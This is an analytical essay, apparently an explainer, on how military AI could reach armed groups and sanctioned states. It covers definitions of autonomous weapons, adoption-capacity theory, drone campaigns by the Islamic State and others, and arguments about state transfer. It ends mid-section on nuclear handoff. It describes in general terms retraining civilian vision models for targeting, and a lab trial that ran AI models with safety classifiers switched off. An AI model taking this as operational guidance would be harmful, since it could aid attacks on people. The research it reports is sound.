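# The spread of military AI to non-state actors and rogue states, and its place in arms control talks

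## Military AI, its spread, and the ways states limit weapons

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, or that anyone uses to carry out an armed attack, including an attack on computer networks. The states that lead in it worry mostly about one another, but they also worry that it will reach insurgents, terrorist organisations, criminal gangs and governments under international sanctions. It can spread by deliberate transfer, when a state knowingly supplies a capability, openly or covertly. It can also spread when a state or company loses exclusive possession of a capability through theft, copying, capture on the battlefield or its own decision to publish. Whether rival powers could agree to prevent either kind of spread depends on what is spreading, to whom, and what sort of agreement they have in mind, and people use the words for all of these loosely.

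### Four examples

Artificial intelligence is a loose term. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take it to mean any computing technique that solves problems only human cognition could once solve, such as interpreting a scene or handling language. Military AI is also a broad category.

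A drone with target recognition carries a camera and a small processor running a neural network trained on many labelled pictures. In each frame of video, the network can mark the patch that probably shows a truck or a tank. The operator sees a box around that patch on the screen and confirms the target. The software can then keep the target centred and steer the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds.

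If the drone no longer waits for confirmation and attacks whatever the network scores as a tank within a given area, it is an autonomous weapon. Such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The change may be a small edit to the software, and the drone need not look any different from the outside.

States have argued over the wording of that definition for more than a decade, without settling it, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty of 1980 whose members decide by consensus. Bruun and colleagues report that some states, including India, Japan and Singapore, want the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, all three, because a looser wording might include ordinary guided missiles. Most others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. China,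 Israel, Russia and the United States insist on the qualifier "lethal". Most states would drop it because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and because the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or damage property. Bruun and colleagues trace these disputes to the states' interest in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

Decision support software advises commanders but does not fire weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), defence contractors have built programs that automatically assign drones to tasks and propose "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The American project to connect sensors and units across all the services has three parts, called sense, make sense and act. AI is used in the second to sort incoming information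 so that a commander can decide sooner. This speed is the attraction, but it also causes concern. When the UN secretary-general collected views on military AI for a report in 2025, the shrinking time for targeting decisions was among the main dangers raised.

The last example is a general-purpose AI model used for cyberattack. Developers train these models, such as those behind the well-known chatbots, for a wide range of work, including writing and programming. Someone who wants to break into a network can have the model search code for flaws, write a program that exploits one, and draft an email that tricks an employee into giving them access. The same skills help defenders find and repair flaws. States listed cyber defence among the opportunities of military AI in their submissions to the secretary-general.

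Not everyone defines military AI this broadly. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, count only systems that the military institutions of nation-states develop, operate or use. That suits their subject, stability between great powers, but it excludes a militia's drone, however well the drone finds its targets, while a definition based on use includes it.

### Built for war, or put to it

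Arms makers build autonomous weapons and command software for war, so a government that wants to restrict their sale knows roughly what to look for and whom to ask. Target recognition software is harder to classify. A contractor may write it for a defence ministry, but a hobbyist can also take a free civilian vision model trained on everyday photographs and retrain it on pictures of armoured vehicles. Export officials call such products dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses.

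Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect the companies' most capable models to be built into existing military tools. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which need large physical plants, while private companies lead the development of AI, which is digital.

AI models can spread in ways that warheads cannot. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. A rival can also reproduce some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking the model many questions and training another model on its answers.

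Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between talks on civilian and military AI. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, have a mandate for non-military uses only. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in a separate process. A general-purpose model that helps an armed group shut down a power station is civilian in origin but military in use, so diplomats in each process could easily leave it to the other.

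### Proliferation, diffusion and a farmer's drone

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or capability to actors that did not have it, when people see that spread as a danger, as with nuclear weapons. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through ordinary trade, copying and learning, as with smartphones, and the term implies no judgment about harm.

Neither word fits an arms race very well. When a state that already has a weapon makes more of them, or better ones, specialists sometimes speak of vertical proliferation, as against the horizontal kind that adds new holders. The Cold War produced plenty of the vertical kind, as the United States and the Soviet Union moved to larger warheads and then put several on one missile. A deal between the two of them could slow that down and leave open whether a third country got the bomb. Military AI has the same two problems. A race between Washington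 and Beijing is one, and a militia's first drone with target recognition is the other. (They do connect, since bigger arsenals leave more to give away or lose, but a cure for the first need not do anything for the second.)

The line between proliferation and diffusion can be hard to draw. For example, a farmer might buy a quadcopter to watch his fields and download free vision software that counts cattle in the video. A militia then buys the drone and software from him second-hand. So far this is diffusion, and nobody has done anything unusual. The militia then retrains the software on pictures of army trucks and rigs the drone to drop a grenade.

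An armed group has gained a new capability, and the army fighting it will certainly call that proliferation. But there was no deliberate transfer, since no state knowingly supplied anything, and no one lost exclusive possession of the drone's technology, since no one had ever had it.

Proliferation seems best defined by use, so that it begins when a militia converts a civilian drone to drop grenades. A definition based on whether the object was designed as a weapon would miss this case even after a grenade fell, and one based on who holds the object would count a drone that a militia wanted only for finding a lost herd. But a definition based on use is hard to enforce. Export officials can inspect an object and look up a buyer, while the conversion happens in a shed after the last sale, with nobody there to check. Whether the drone is a danger also depends on who is judging, since the villagers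 the militia defends may be glad of it.

If an intelligence officer from a neighbouring state buys the farmer's drone and passes it to the militia for use against the army, the case is instead classed as a deliberate transfer. Whether the drone is also an autonomous weapon is a separate question that depends on whether a person or the software picks the truck as the target.

"Loss of control" has at least three meanings in this field. Writers on AI safety usually mean an AI system that acts against its operators. In UN documents on military AI, the phrase refers to the loss of human control over the use of force. In discussions of how a capability spreads, it means that a state or company is no longer the only one to have it.

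### Armed groups and "rogue states"

A non-state armed group is an organised armed body that is not part of a state's forces. Insurgents, terrorist organisations, drug cartels and militias all qualify, but a lone attacker does not. The term does not imply a judgement about whether the group's cause is just, unlike "terrorist", which also has no commonly accepted definition. These groups vary in their independence from governments. Some fight the state, others fight beside it, and some are paramilitary forces that governments set up and can disown. A state that deliberately transferred military AI would most likely give it to a group it already backs.

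Non-state groups can also become governments. The Taliban, which retook Afghanistan in August 2021, have since announced 3,651 diplomatic engagements with 103 countries and entities, according to a September 2026 Korea JoongAng Daily article, *'Rogue states' find way back to diplomatic stage as pragmatism outweighs principles*. The article also covers North Korea, Myanmar and Syria.

"Rogue state" is a label for a government that, in the speaker's view, defies international rules. Talk of "pariah" or "outlaw" states goes back to the 1970s, according to the Wilson Center's account of a book by Robert Litwak, a critic of rogue-state policy. Matthew Frakes's doctoral dissertation, *Rogue States*, traces the idea from the early Reagan years to the aftermath of the Gulf War, when Washington needed something to replace the containment of Soviet power. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national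 security adviser, named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya in what became the best-known list. American officials of the time used "rogue", "outlaw" and "backlash" almost interchangeably, according to American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, which suggests they were not applying set criteria.

O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, found no objective criteria for the label "rogue state". Observers could say that the five countries all pursued weapons of mass destruction, supported terrorism, disregarded human rights and were loudly hostile to the United States. The last of these shows that the label is subjective, since it describes a government's attitude to the government applying it. O'Sullivan also thought the label did practical harm because it implied that these countries were beyond rehabilitation, which left punishment as the only policy, and pushed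 Washington to treat very different states alike. Litwak made much the same complaint.

The State Department dropped the term "rogue states" in June 2000 in favour of "states of concern". Its spokesman, Richard Boucher, agreed in the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000) that the countries on the old list were now all states of concern. When a reporter asked whether Pakistan was one too, he replied that he was not trying to create new categories. He later said the old category had "outlived its usefulness".

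People kept using the label after the announcement, and by 2026 they were applying it to very different states. In March of that year Israel's ambassador to India spoke of a "rogue state that already has nuclear weapons". He named no country, but Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected the remark and accused Israel of "rogue conduct" in Gaza, according to Dawn's *FO launches diplomatic counteroffensive over US, Israeli claims*. In April Michael Greif, an American attorney, argued in Small Wars Journal's *Is the United States Drifting Toward Rogue State Perception?* (2026) that the United States itself risked gaining that reputation, citing its withdrawal from 66 international organisations among other things. He also notes that the term has no formal standing in international law. Only North Korea appears on both Lake's list and the Korean newspaper's list from 32 years later.

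UN sanctions offer a more neutral test because no single country can impose them. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The label "sanctioned state" therefore refers to a dated, written decision.

The test still needs some care, because a country's name in the title of a sanctions regime does not mean its government is at fault. According to a United Nations page that counts 14 such regimes, the Security Council now prefers measures against named people and organisations to the blanket sanctions of the late twentieth century. The page's examples include Haiti, Yemen and Somalia, where armed groups are a large part of the target. North Korea's weapons programmes, by contrast, are the government's own.

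Whether Iran is a sanctioned state is disputed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" of old sanctions in August 2025, and according to the United Nations Secretariat those sanctions applied again from 27 September. Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, hold that the mechanism never took effect. Because permanent members have a veto, they and the countries they protect are unlikely to appear on any list of sanctioned states, whatever they do.

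### Four ways to limit a weapon

Non-proliferation measures aim to stop a weapon reaching new holders, without necessarily limiting those who already have it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world gave up the option of nuclear weapons while five recognised powers kept theirs. Arms control is broader and covers any agreed limits between states on having, making, using or transferring weapons. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, capped the long-range nuclear warheads each could deploy until it expired in February 2026. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Fujimoto and Benz argue that rivals sign these agreements because war is not a zero-sum game, and both sides can gain by giving up the weapons that make a crisis unstable.

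Disarmament reduces or eliminates weapons that states already hold. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges its members to destroy their chemical arsenals, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Supplier controls are export restrictions that sellers impose without the agreement of the buyers they refuse. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have restricted exports of missiles and large drones in this way since 1987. The categories overlap. Washington and Moscow negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as arms control, but it was also disarmament because it eliminated a whole class of missile.

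Most such agreements depend on verification, which lets each party check that the others comply. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. Fujimoto and Benz stress that no comparable instrument can show experts on both sides in advance that an AI system will not behave harmfully. Inspectors would face the same problem with the two drones described earlier, one that waits for a person's confirmation and one that doesn't, but would have no such measurement to tell them apart. Where states cannot yet agree on limits, they sometimes settle for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

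None of the four methods does much to limit the farmer's drone. Militias do not sign treaties, so arms control and disarmament bind only the states around them. A non-proliferation pledge might restrain the neighbouring state's intelligence officer, but it would not affect the farmer. Supplier controls could in principle cover the drone's processor, if suppliers were willing to refuse it to farmers as well.

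## What a small force needs to use military AI, and what such forces have shown

A militia that has bought a farmer's drone already has limited access to military AI. Its members can download free vision software, along with any model that someone has retrained on pictures of army trucks and posted online. But a force can use military AI only when it can make the technology work repeatedly in combat against an enemy who is trying to stop it, and can carry on after losing its first few drones or the only member who understands the software.

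People who warn about armed groups using AI tend to point to the groups' access to the technology, because access is easy to show. Evidence of use is scarcer and harder to interpret. For most of the groups in this debate, there is plenty of evidence that they use drones and very little that they use AI, and writers quite often treat evidence of drones as evidence of AI.

### What a force has to bring together

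A small force needs a machine to carry out the attack, a model, data to fit the model to its targets, computing power, people with the right skills, and an organisation that can change its habits. Some of these are much easier to pass on to others than the rest.

The model is the easiest part to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz pointed out that training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, but that the finished algorithm is software, which runs on much less and spreads more easily. A company that publishes an open-weight model has paid for the training and given away the result. A group that only wants to recognise vehicles in a video does not need the most advanced model. Computing power would matter a lot to a group that wanted to build a capable general-purpose model from scratch,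 but it is hard to see why an armed group would try.

Data are harder to get. Photographs of everyday objects are abundant, and models trained on them can already recognise trucks. Pictures of a particular army's vehicles as a small drone sees them, from above, in bad light and half hidden under netting, are much scarcer, and an army that flies thousands of missions collects more of them than a militia does. Once someone publishes such a collection, others can copy it for free, but the pictures lose some of their value if the enemy changes the netting. Horowitz made a related point about state militaries, whose systems need protection against hacking and deliberate deception that civilian products mostly do not need. Software that recognises trucks well in a civilian test may do badly against soldiers who are trying to fool it.

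Drones are cheap by military standards, but someone has to pay for each one, get it past customs and replace it when it crashes.

Skills and organisation are the hardest to copy. Manuals and videos can teach some of the skills, but the rest come with practice. The force also has to decide what its drones are for, take good fighters off other work to fly and repair them, train replacements, keep spare parts, and pass what the drones see to its mortar crews. Rich armies find this difficult too. The American armed forces have ample access to AI, but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which uses autonomous drones as its case study, counts eight bottlenecks they have to get through to achieve the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants.

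### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz (2010) argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that whether an actor adopts a new way of fighting depends on whether it can afford to buy or build the technology and whether it can make the changes in recruiting, training and operations that the new method requires. He called this adoption-capacity theory. The first requirement is easier to meet when a technology has a civilian market, because commercial demand speeds its spread. The second is harder to meet when a new method threatens the people with the most prestige in an organisation, as drones threaten the standing of fighter pilots in an air force.

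The theory is about ways of fighting, of which a device is only one part. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and thought of carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the big guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship, and they realized that a carrier could act as a floating airfield and strike on its own.

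Carriers are expensive and disruptive to adopt, and most countries have gone without them. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz found that these countries much prefer to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little organisational change, so money has been the main obstacle, and that obstacle is shrinking as knowledge spreads. Suicide bombing is the case most relevant to small groups. It needs no advanced technology, but a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, and it loses those members and their knowledge. A long-established group with several layers of command also has more people who can block the tactic. Horowitz used this to explain why the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never took up suicide bombing, while al-Qaeda did.

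Horowitz's 2018 article on AI is about states, so applying it to small groups is an inference. AI that supports something a group already does, such as software that helps a drone team keep a target in the frame, is cheap and changes little, so it should spread quickly to almost anyone who wants it. Large attacks by drones without pilots would require much more change, even if the drones became very cheap, because a group would need something like a factory and a supply system, and commanders who trust the software. Young groups without a settled way of fighting should manage this better than old ones. Command software that combines reports from many sensors is probably out of reach for any group without a state behind it. Horowitz thought such software might have no obvious civilian counterpart, which would make it hard even for other states to copy.

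However, Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, reworked the suicide-bombing case and found that it did not support the theory. They and Horowitz then disagreed, in part, about how to measure a group's flexibility. Horowitz had used age, reasoning that older organisations are more rigid, and had counted the years from each group's founding to 2006. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, objected that under this method a group founded in 1983 that survived for only a year would count as 23 years old. They also noted that 18 of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide bombing had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have been more flexible, or people who already wanted to carry out suicide attacks may have founded them.

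They argued instead that groups turn to suicide bombing when they face an army too strong to attack in other ways. They measured that strength by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, and once they included it, Horowitz's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so a count of armoured vehicles measures the wrong thing. His critics granted that the measure was imperfect.

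The most useful part of their criticism for military AI is that Horowitz counted every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so, when some may not have wanted to. Similarly, a group without AI may lack the people to run it, or may find mortars and roadside bombs sufficient. In separate work, the critics did find that organisational problems hold back the spread of drone warfare, which is much closer to military AI than suicide bombing is.

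### The case that AI lowers both barriers

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that armed groups would soon be able to turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons. Commercial drones could already fly through dense obstacles and lock on to a particular person. He thought that once somebody adapted their software for killing, it would inevitably spread around the world, with no practical way to stop it.

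Russell also argued that a small group can use only a few remotely piloted weapons at a time, because each needs a pilot, but could launch a very large number of autonomous weapons. He expected purpose-built chips to shrink them to a few centimetres across, at which point a million would fit in a shipping container, and he classed weapons in such quantities as weapons of mass destruction. In Horowitz's terms, free software lowers the cost, and doing without pilots lowers the demands on the organisation.

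Russell conceded that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would not be very different from the piloted drones that groups already had. He expected either technology to raise the death toll in the worst attacks on civilians from tens to hundreds. The exception was assassination, because an autonomous drone needs no radio link that could be jammed or traced.

The argument about pilots is good, but a drone force also needs people to buy, arm, store and launch the machines, and a group doing this for thousands of drones is easier for an intelligence service to find. Russell himself wanted governments to look out for anyone stockpiling components or building assembly lines. That advice makes sense only if a very large attack remains an industrial undertaking, which adoption-capacity theory suggests a small group would struggle to manage.

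In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons partly because destroying the wrong target has political and moral consequences. Terrorist groups that attack civilians often worry less about this, so a crude open model may be good enough for them. Fishman therefore thinks that such groups, though weaker than states at developing AI, are better at putting rudimentary versions of it to use. If so, they would need fewer engineers and testers than a larger force would.

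Fishman doesn't claim that this has happened yet. He writes that militants are not leading the AI revolution and that autonomous force is still a work in progress even in Ukraine and the Levant. In 2007, he recalls, he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was so slow to take up social media, and three years later it was doing so in earnest. He expects attacks with simple autonomous weapons within the next few years, but he wrote most of the article in late 2024, so part of that period may already have passed. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and he discloses this commercial interest.

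Horowitz himself now stresses how far the technology has spread. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he describes an era of "precise mass", in which AI, commercial manufacturing and fifty-year-old guidance technology have widened access to essentially any country. He was speaking of countries, though, and even a poor country has an army to build on.

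### The Islamic State around Mosul

The Islamic State's drone campaign of 2016 and 2017 is the best-documented case of a small force turning large numbers of civilian machines into weapons. Rassler (2018) reconstructed it in *The Islamic State and Drones*, written for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining the drone. By the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 aerial bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, recalled a day when some 70 drones appeared and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped.

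The drone programme was inexpensive but had a substantial organisation behind it. Files that the Associated Press examined in Mosul pointed to spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon set up a $700 million programme to counter the threat. The group and its agents bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh. A central bureaucracy ran the manufacturing. Rassler thinks planning began at least a year before the bombing.

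AI plays no part in Rassler's account. People flew the drones and trained in pilot schools, and some operators used the drones' view from above to guide suicide drivers through the streets by radio or phone. The weapons were effective enough without AI, although Rassler notes that they did not kill large numbers of people.

The campaign then collapsed quickly. In the summer of 2017 American aircraft bombed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who, according to the US military, were responsible for the drone supply. Observers reported only seven Islamic State drones in September. Shops around the world were still selling quadcopters, so access in the broad sense had barely changed. The group was also losing Mosul and much of its other territory, so it is impossible to say how much the strikes alone contributed to the collapse.

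Horowitz's theory fits the Islamic State's case well, since the technology was cheap and the group had an administration able to use it. Russell's argument about pilots also fits, because a group with autonomous drones would have had no pilot schools to lose, though it would still have needed the depots and workshops.

Others soon copied the method, with Iraqi government units among the first. In October 2017, Mexican police arrested four men in Guanajuato who had a drone fitted with an explosive.

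### Houthis, Hezbollah, Sahel groups and cartels

Tran, in *Leveling the Battlefield*, cites researchers who documented 440 cases of non-state groups using armed drones between 2016 and 2020. At its peak rate in Mosul, the Islamic State alone would have reached 440 attacks in about four to seven months, so the researchers may have counted episodes instead of single attacks. Either way, armed drones have become common among such groups. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 per cent of the attacks in the Middle East and North Africa.

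The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, are probably the most capable of these groups. In 2022 they attacked oil tankers and airport infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates. According to a 2025 article in Small Wars Journal, groups with state support have learned to attack with many drones at once, which takes more technical and logistical skill than single flights. *Houthi Aerial Capabilities*, García's assessment for a private intelligence firm, reports that the Houthis' attacks and air defences both improved significantly in 2025, and credits illicit supply from Iran as well as production in Yemen.

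Most of this can be explained without AI. A drone can fly to coordinates entered before launch, as cruise missiles have done for decades, and Russell lists such weapons among those armed groups already had before autonomous weapons arrived. Target recognition would be more useful against a moving ship, so attacks at sea are a sensible place to look for it. But a hit on a ship doesn't prove that target recognition was used, because a human operator with a camera, or good information about the ship's course, could produce the same result.

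Tran writes that Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement, has also shown sophisticated drone attack capabilities against states. She names no AI system in either group's drones. In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at an Israeli army base near Binyamina, though a drone following a preset route could have done this without AI. Hezbollah may still use AI in its weapons, but Tran's account does not document it.

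She does describe one use of AI by such groups, in propaganda. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iranian-backed groups circulated fabricated footage and images that they had made with generative AI. Although this isn't an armed attack, it is what adoption-capacity theory would predict, because the tools cost next to nothing and a media office that already makes videos hardly has to change to use them.

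The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has dropped explosives from small drones in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2023. Most of these drones are commercial quadcopters of the kind a person flies by radio. Such attacks don't require AI, though JNIM may have used it.

Sahel groups could also learn from other groups without having many engineers of their own. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), links the rapid spread of drones among Myanmar's armed groups to commercial components, improvised production, open-source knowledge and decentralised networks for sharing it. Skills may therefore be easier to pass on than the example of the hierarchical Islamic State suggests.

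Criminal cartels' use of AI has been claimed more often than shown. Tran states that drug cartels and other criminal organisations have adopted AI-enabled drones. Her evidence is a US Department of Homeland Security warning about "narcodrones" and a $5,000 drone that can carry about 35 pounds of drugs or weapons over a border, which doesn't require AI. She writes only that AI could allow machines to identify and attack border agents. Her claim that cartels have already adopted AI therefore gives the impression that a threat has already arrived.

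### Drones that governments announce

Unlike all these groups, North Korea and Iran have arms industries, state laboratories and large armies. According to adoption-capacity theory, they are therefore much more likely to use military AI, and both governments often talk about it.

In March 2025 North Korea's state news agency reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with new AI technology. That September it reported that he had called for faster work on AI at another drone test. In January 2025 the Iranian news agency Tasnim reported that Iran's army had received 1,000 new drones, and listed autonomous flight among their features.

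These claims come from the governments or from media close to them. They are good evidence of what the two governments want, and want others to believe, but poor evidence of what the drones can do. State media footage of a test can show a drone hitting a tank without showing who or what found the tank. "Autonomous flight" is also vague, because it can describe either an autopilot that follows a route or a weapon that looks for its own targets. Only the second would be new in any important way.

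Outside experts should still take these claims more seriously than similar ones about a cartel. According to a United Nations document on new military technologies, some states have already tested or fielded uncrewed systems that navigate autonomously and others that move in swarms. The document calls such systems "increasingly attractive" to non-state actors, which describes demand. It is therefore plausible that North Korea and Iran have AI in their drones, as claimed, but the public announcements don't show how good it is.

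### A laboratory test of AI help

AI might supply some of the skills that a small group lacks. Fishman points to programming, where AI has let people who are not engineers build things. Researchers can test whether it does the same for physical work, and the largest public trial of this kind was in biology.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety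 classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, we can learn little from this result about the size of any effect. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

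The other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On one of these, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

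Participants often failed to get what they needed from the models, which made mistakes on the more technical work. Those who used AI the most did no better than the rest. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial shows that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with the rates they found, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since better models and tools have appeared and people are learning to use them.

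Applying these results to drones takes some guesswork. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an armed group would have to find for itself. But a beginner who flies a drone badly sees the mistake at once and can try again in minutes, whereas cells can take days to die after a mistake. Retraining a vision model is also done on a computer, where AI can do much of the job itself instead of guiding a person through manual work. So AI may help a group with its software a good deal more than it helped these students, and do much less for its supply lines or discipline.

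### What would count as evidence

Anyone claiming that a group has military AI should first specify what the AI does. On a drone, software may steer, recognise a truck, follow a truck that a person has chosen, or choose which truck to attack. Reports often call all four "AI-enabled", but only the last makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

Outside observers can rarely tell these apart. In August 2026, when the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross renewed their call for rules, Counter-IED Report's *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) still described reports of fully autonomous and AI-guided drones on the battlefield as unconfirmed. In November Anews, a Turkish news outlet, similarly noted that public information does not always show how far a human was involved in a particular attack. The people with the best information may also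 have reasons to exaggerate. An army that has lost a base to a militia may prefer to blame advanced technology, and the militia may prefer that explanation too.

The best physical evidence would be a captured drone with a working AI model in its memory, examined by specialists independent of both sides. In a partial precedent, Conflict Armament Research traced nine captured Islamic State quadcopters back through their buyers and sellers after the fighting in Iraq and Syria. Reading the software would be harder than tracing a serial number, especially when the drone blows itself up.

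When there is no wreckage to examine, the pattern of an attack can help show whether the drones used AI. If a group with a few dozen trained pilots sent hundreds of drones after moving vehicles at the same time, which is the sort of attack Russell fears, the attack would be hard to explain without AI. A drone that keeps following a truck despite radio jamming is weaker evidence, because some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that jamming doesn't affect.

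Even a captured drone with a working AI model would show only that a group had AI once. An ally might have supplied a single batch, already programmed, and the group might be unable to repair the drones or adapt them when the enemy changed its camouflage. To conclude that the group could use military AI, investigators would want to see attacks continue for months in more than one place, updated software, and new operators replacing those who had died. They would also want some sign that the AI made a difference, such as more hits or fewer pilots. The Islamic State met most of that standard in 2017 with manually flown drones, then lost the ability within months.

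## When a state hands military AI to a group or a sanctioned state

If an armed group cannot train a model or build drones itself, a friendly government could deliberately transfer the technology, for example by sending pre-programmed drones and someone to explain the controls. Whether governments will do this with military AI depends largely on the consequences they expect to face.

### From open sale to looking away

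In an open sale, the supplier signs a contract and may advertise it. In covert supply, it hides what it sends. Shared production goes further, because the supplier provides designs, tools or places on an assembly line, and the recipient may eventually make the weapon itself. Training passes on skills, with or without hardware. The weakest form is tolerated resale, in which a government knowingly lets a customer or trader pass on its goods.

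How much a recipient gains from military AI depends partly on what the supplier hands over. A drone sold with a locked model lets the buyer use the software but not adapt it. If the supplier also provides the model's weights, the training images and a few engineers, the buyer can keep the software working after the enemy changes its camouflage.

Covert suppliers try to hide their deliveries. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, described cargo aircraft that stopped broadcasting their position and ships that paused unloading during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph the port.

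It can be even harder to prove that a government knew. In 2019, three companies based in the United Arab Emirates planned and financed a private military operation for Khalifa Haftar, the commander then attacking Libya's government. The operation was meant to give him helicopters, armed drones, cyber capabilities and a cell for choosing targets. The Panel found that the companies and the people running them had broken the embargo. Calling the operation a state transfer would also require proof that officials knew about it and let it go ahead.

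### The argument from nuclear weapons

The fear that a hostile state might secretly pass a nuclear bomb to terrorists helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that this fear was largely unfounded.

The argument starts with the leader's motive. A leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly, with missiles or special forces, and would not need to trust outsiders with the operation. Using terrorists makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to remain anonymous.

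Lieber and Press then argue that the victims would identify the terrorists. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they used a decade of data on conventional ones. Investigators had identified the terrorists behind about 40 per cent of attacks that killed no more than four people and 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). Lieber and Press, in *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), put the figure at 36 of 37 (97 per cent) for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major American ally.

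Once investigators know the group, the argument continues, they can find its sponsor, because few terrorist groups have a state sponsor and those that do usually have only one. A government handing over a bomb would also choose a group it had trusted for years, making the link easier to find. In their policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Lieber and Press call it implausible that Pakistan would entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, or that Iran would entrust its survival to the Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba. They counted Pakistan as the only state sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

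The last premise is that devastating retaliation would follow. If so, giving a bomb to terrorists is as dangerous for a government as using the bomb itself.

The 97 per cent figure comes from only 37 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86 per cent. It also measures only how often investigators identified the group. To link the group to a state, Lieber and Press rely on a list of known sponsors, which involves judgment, and on reasoning about whom a sponsor would trust. Press acknowledged that counting Iran as a sponsor of al-Qaeda was a close call, and said he and Lieber did so because it worked against their own argument. These weaknesses matter little for nuclear weapons, because there are so few possible suspects.

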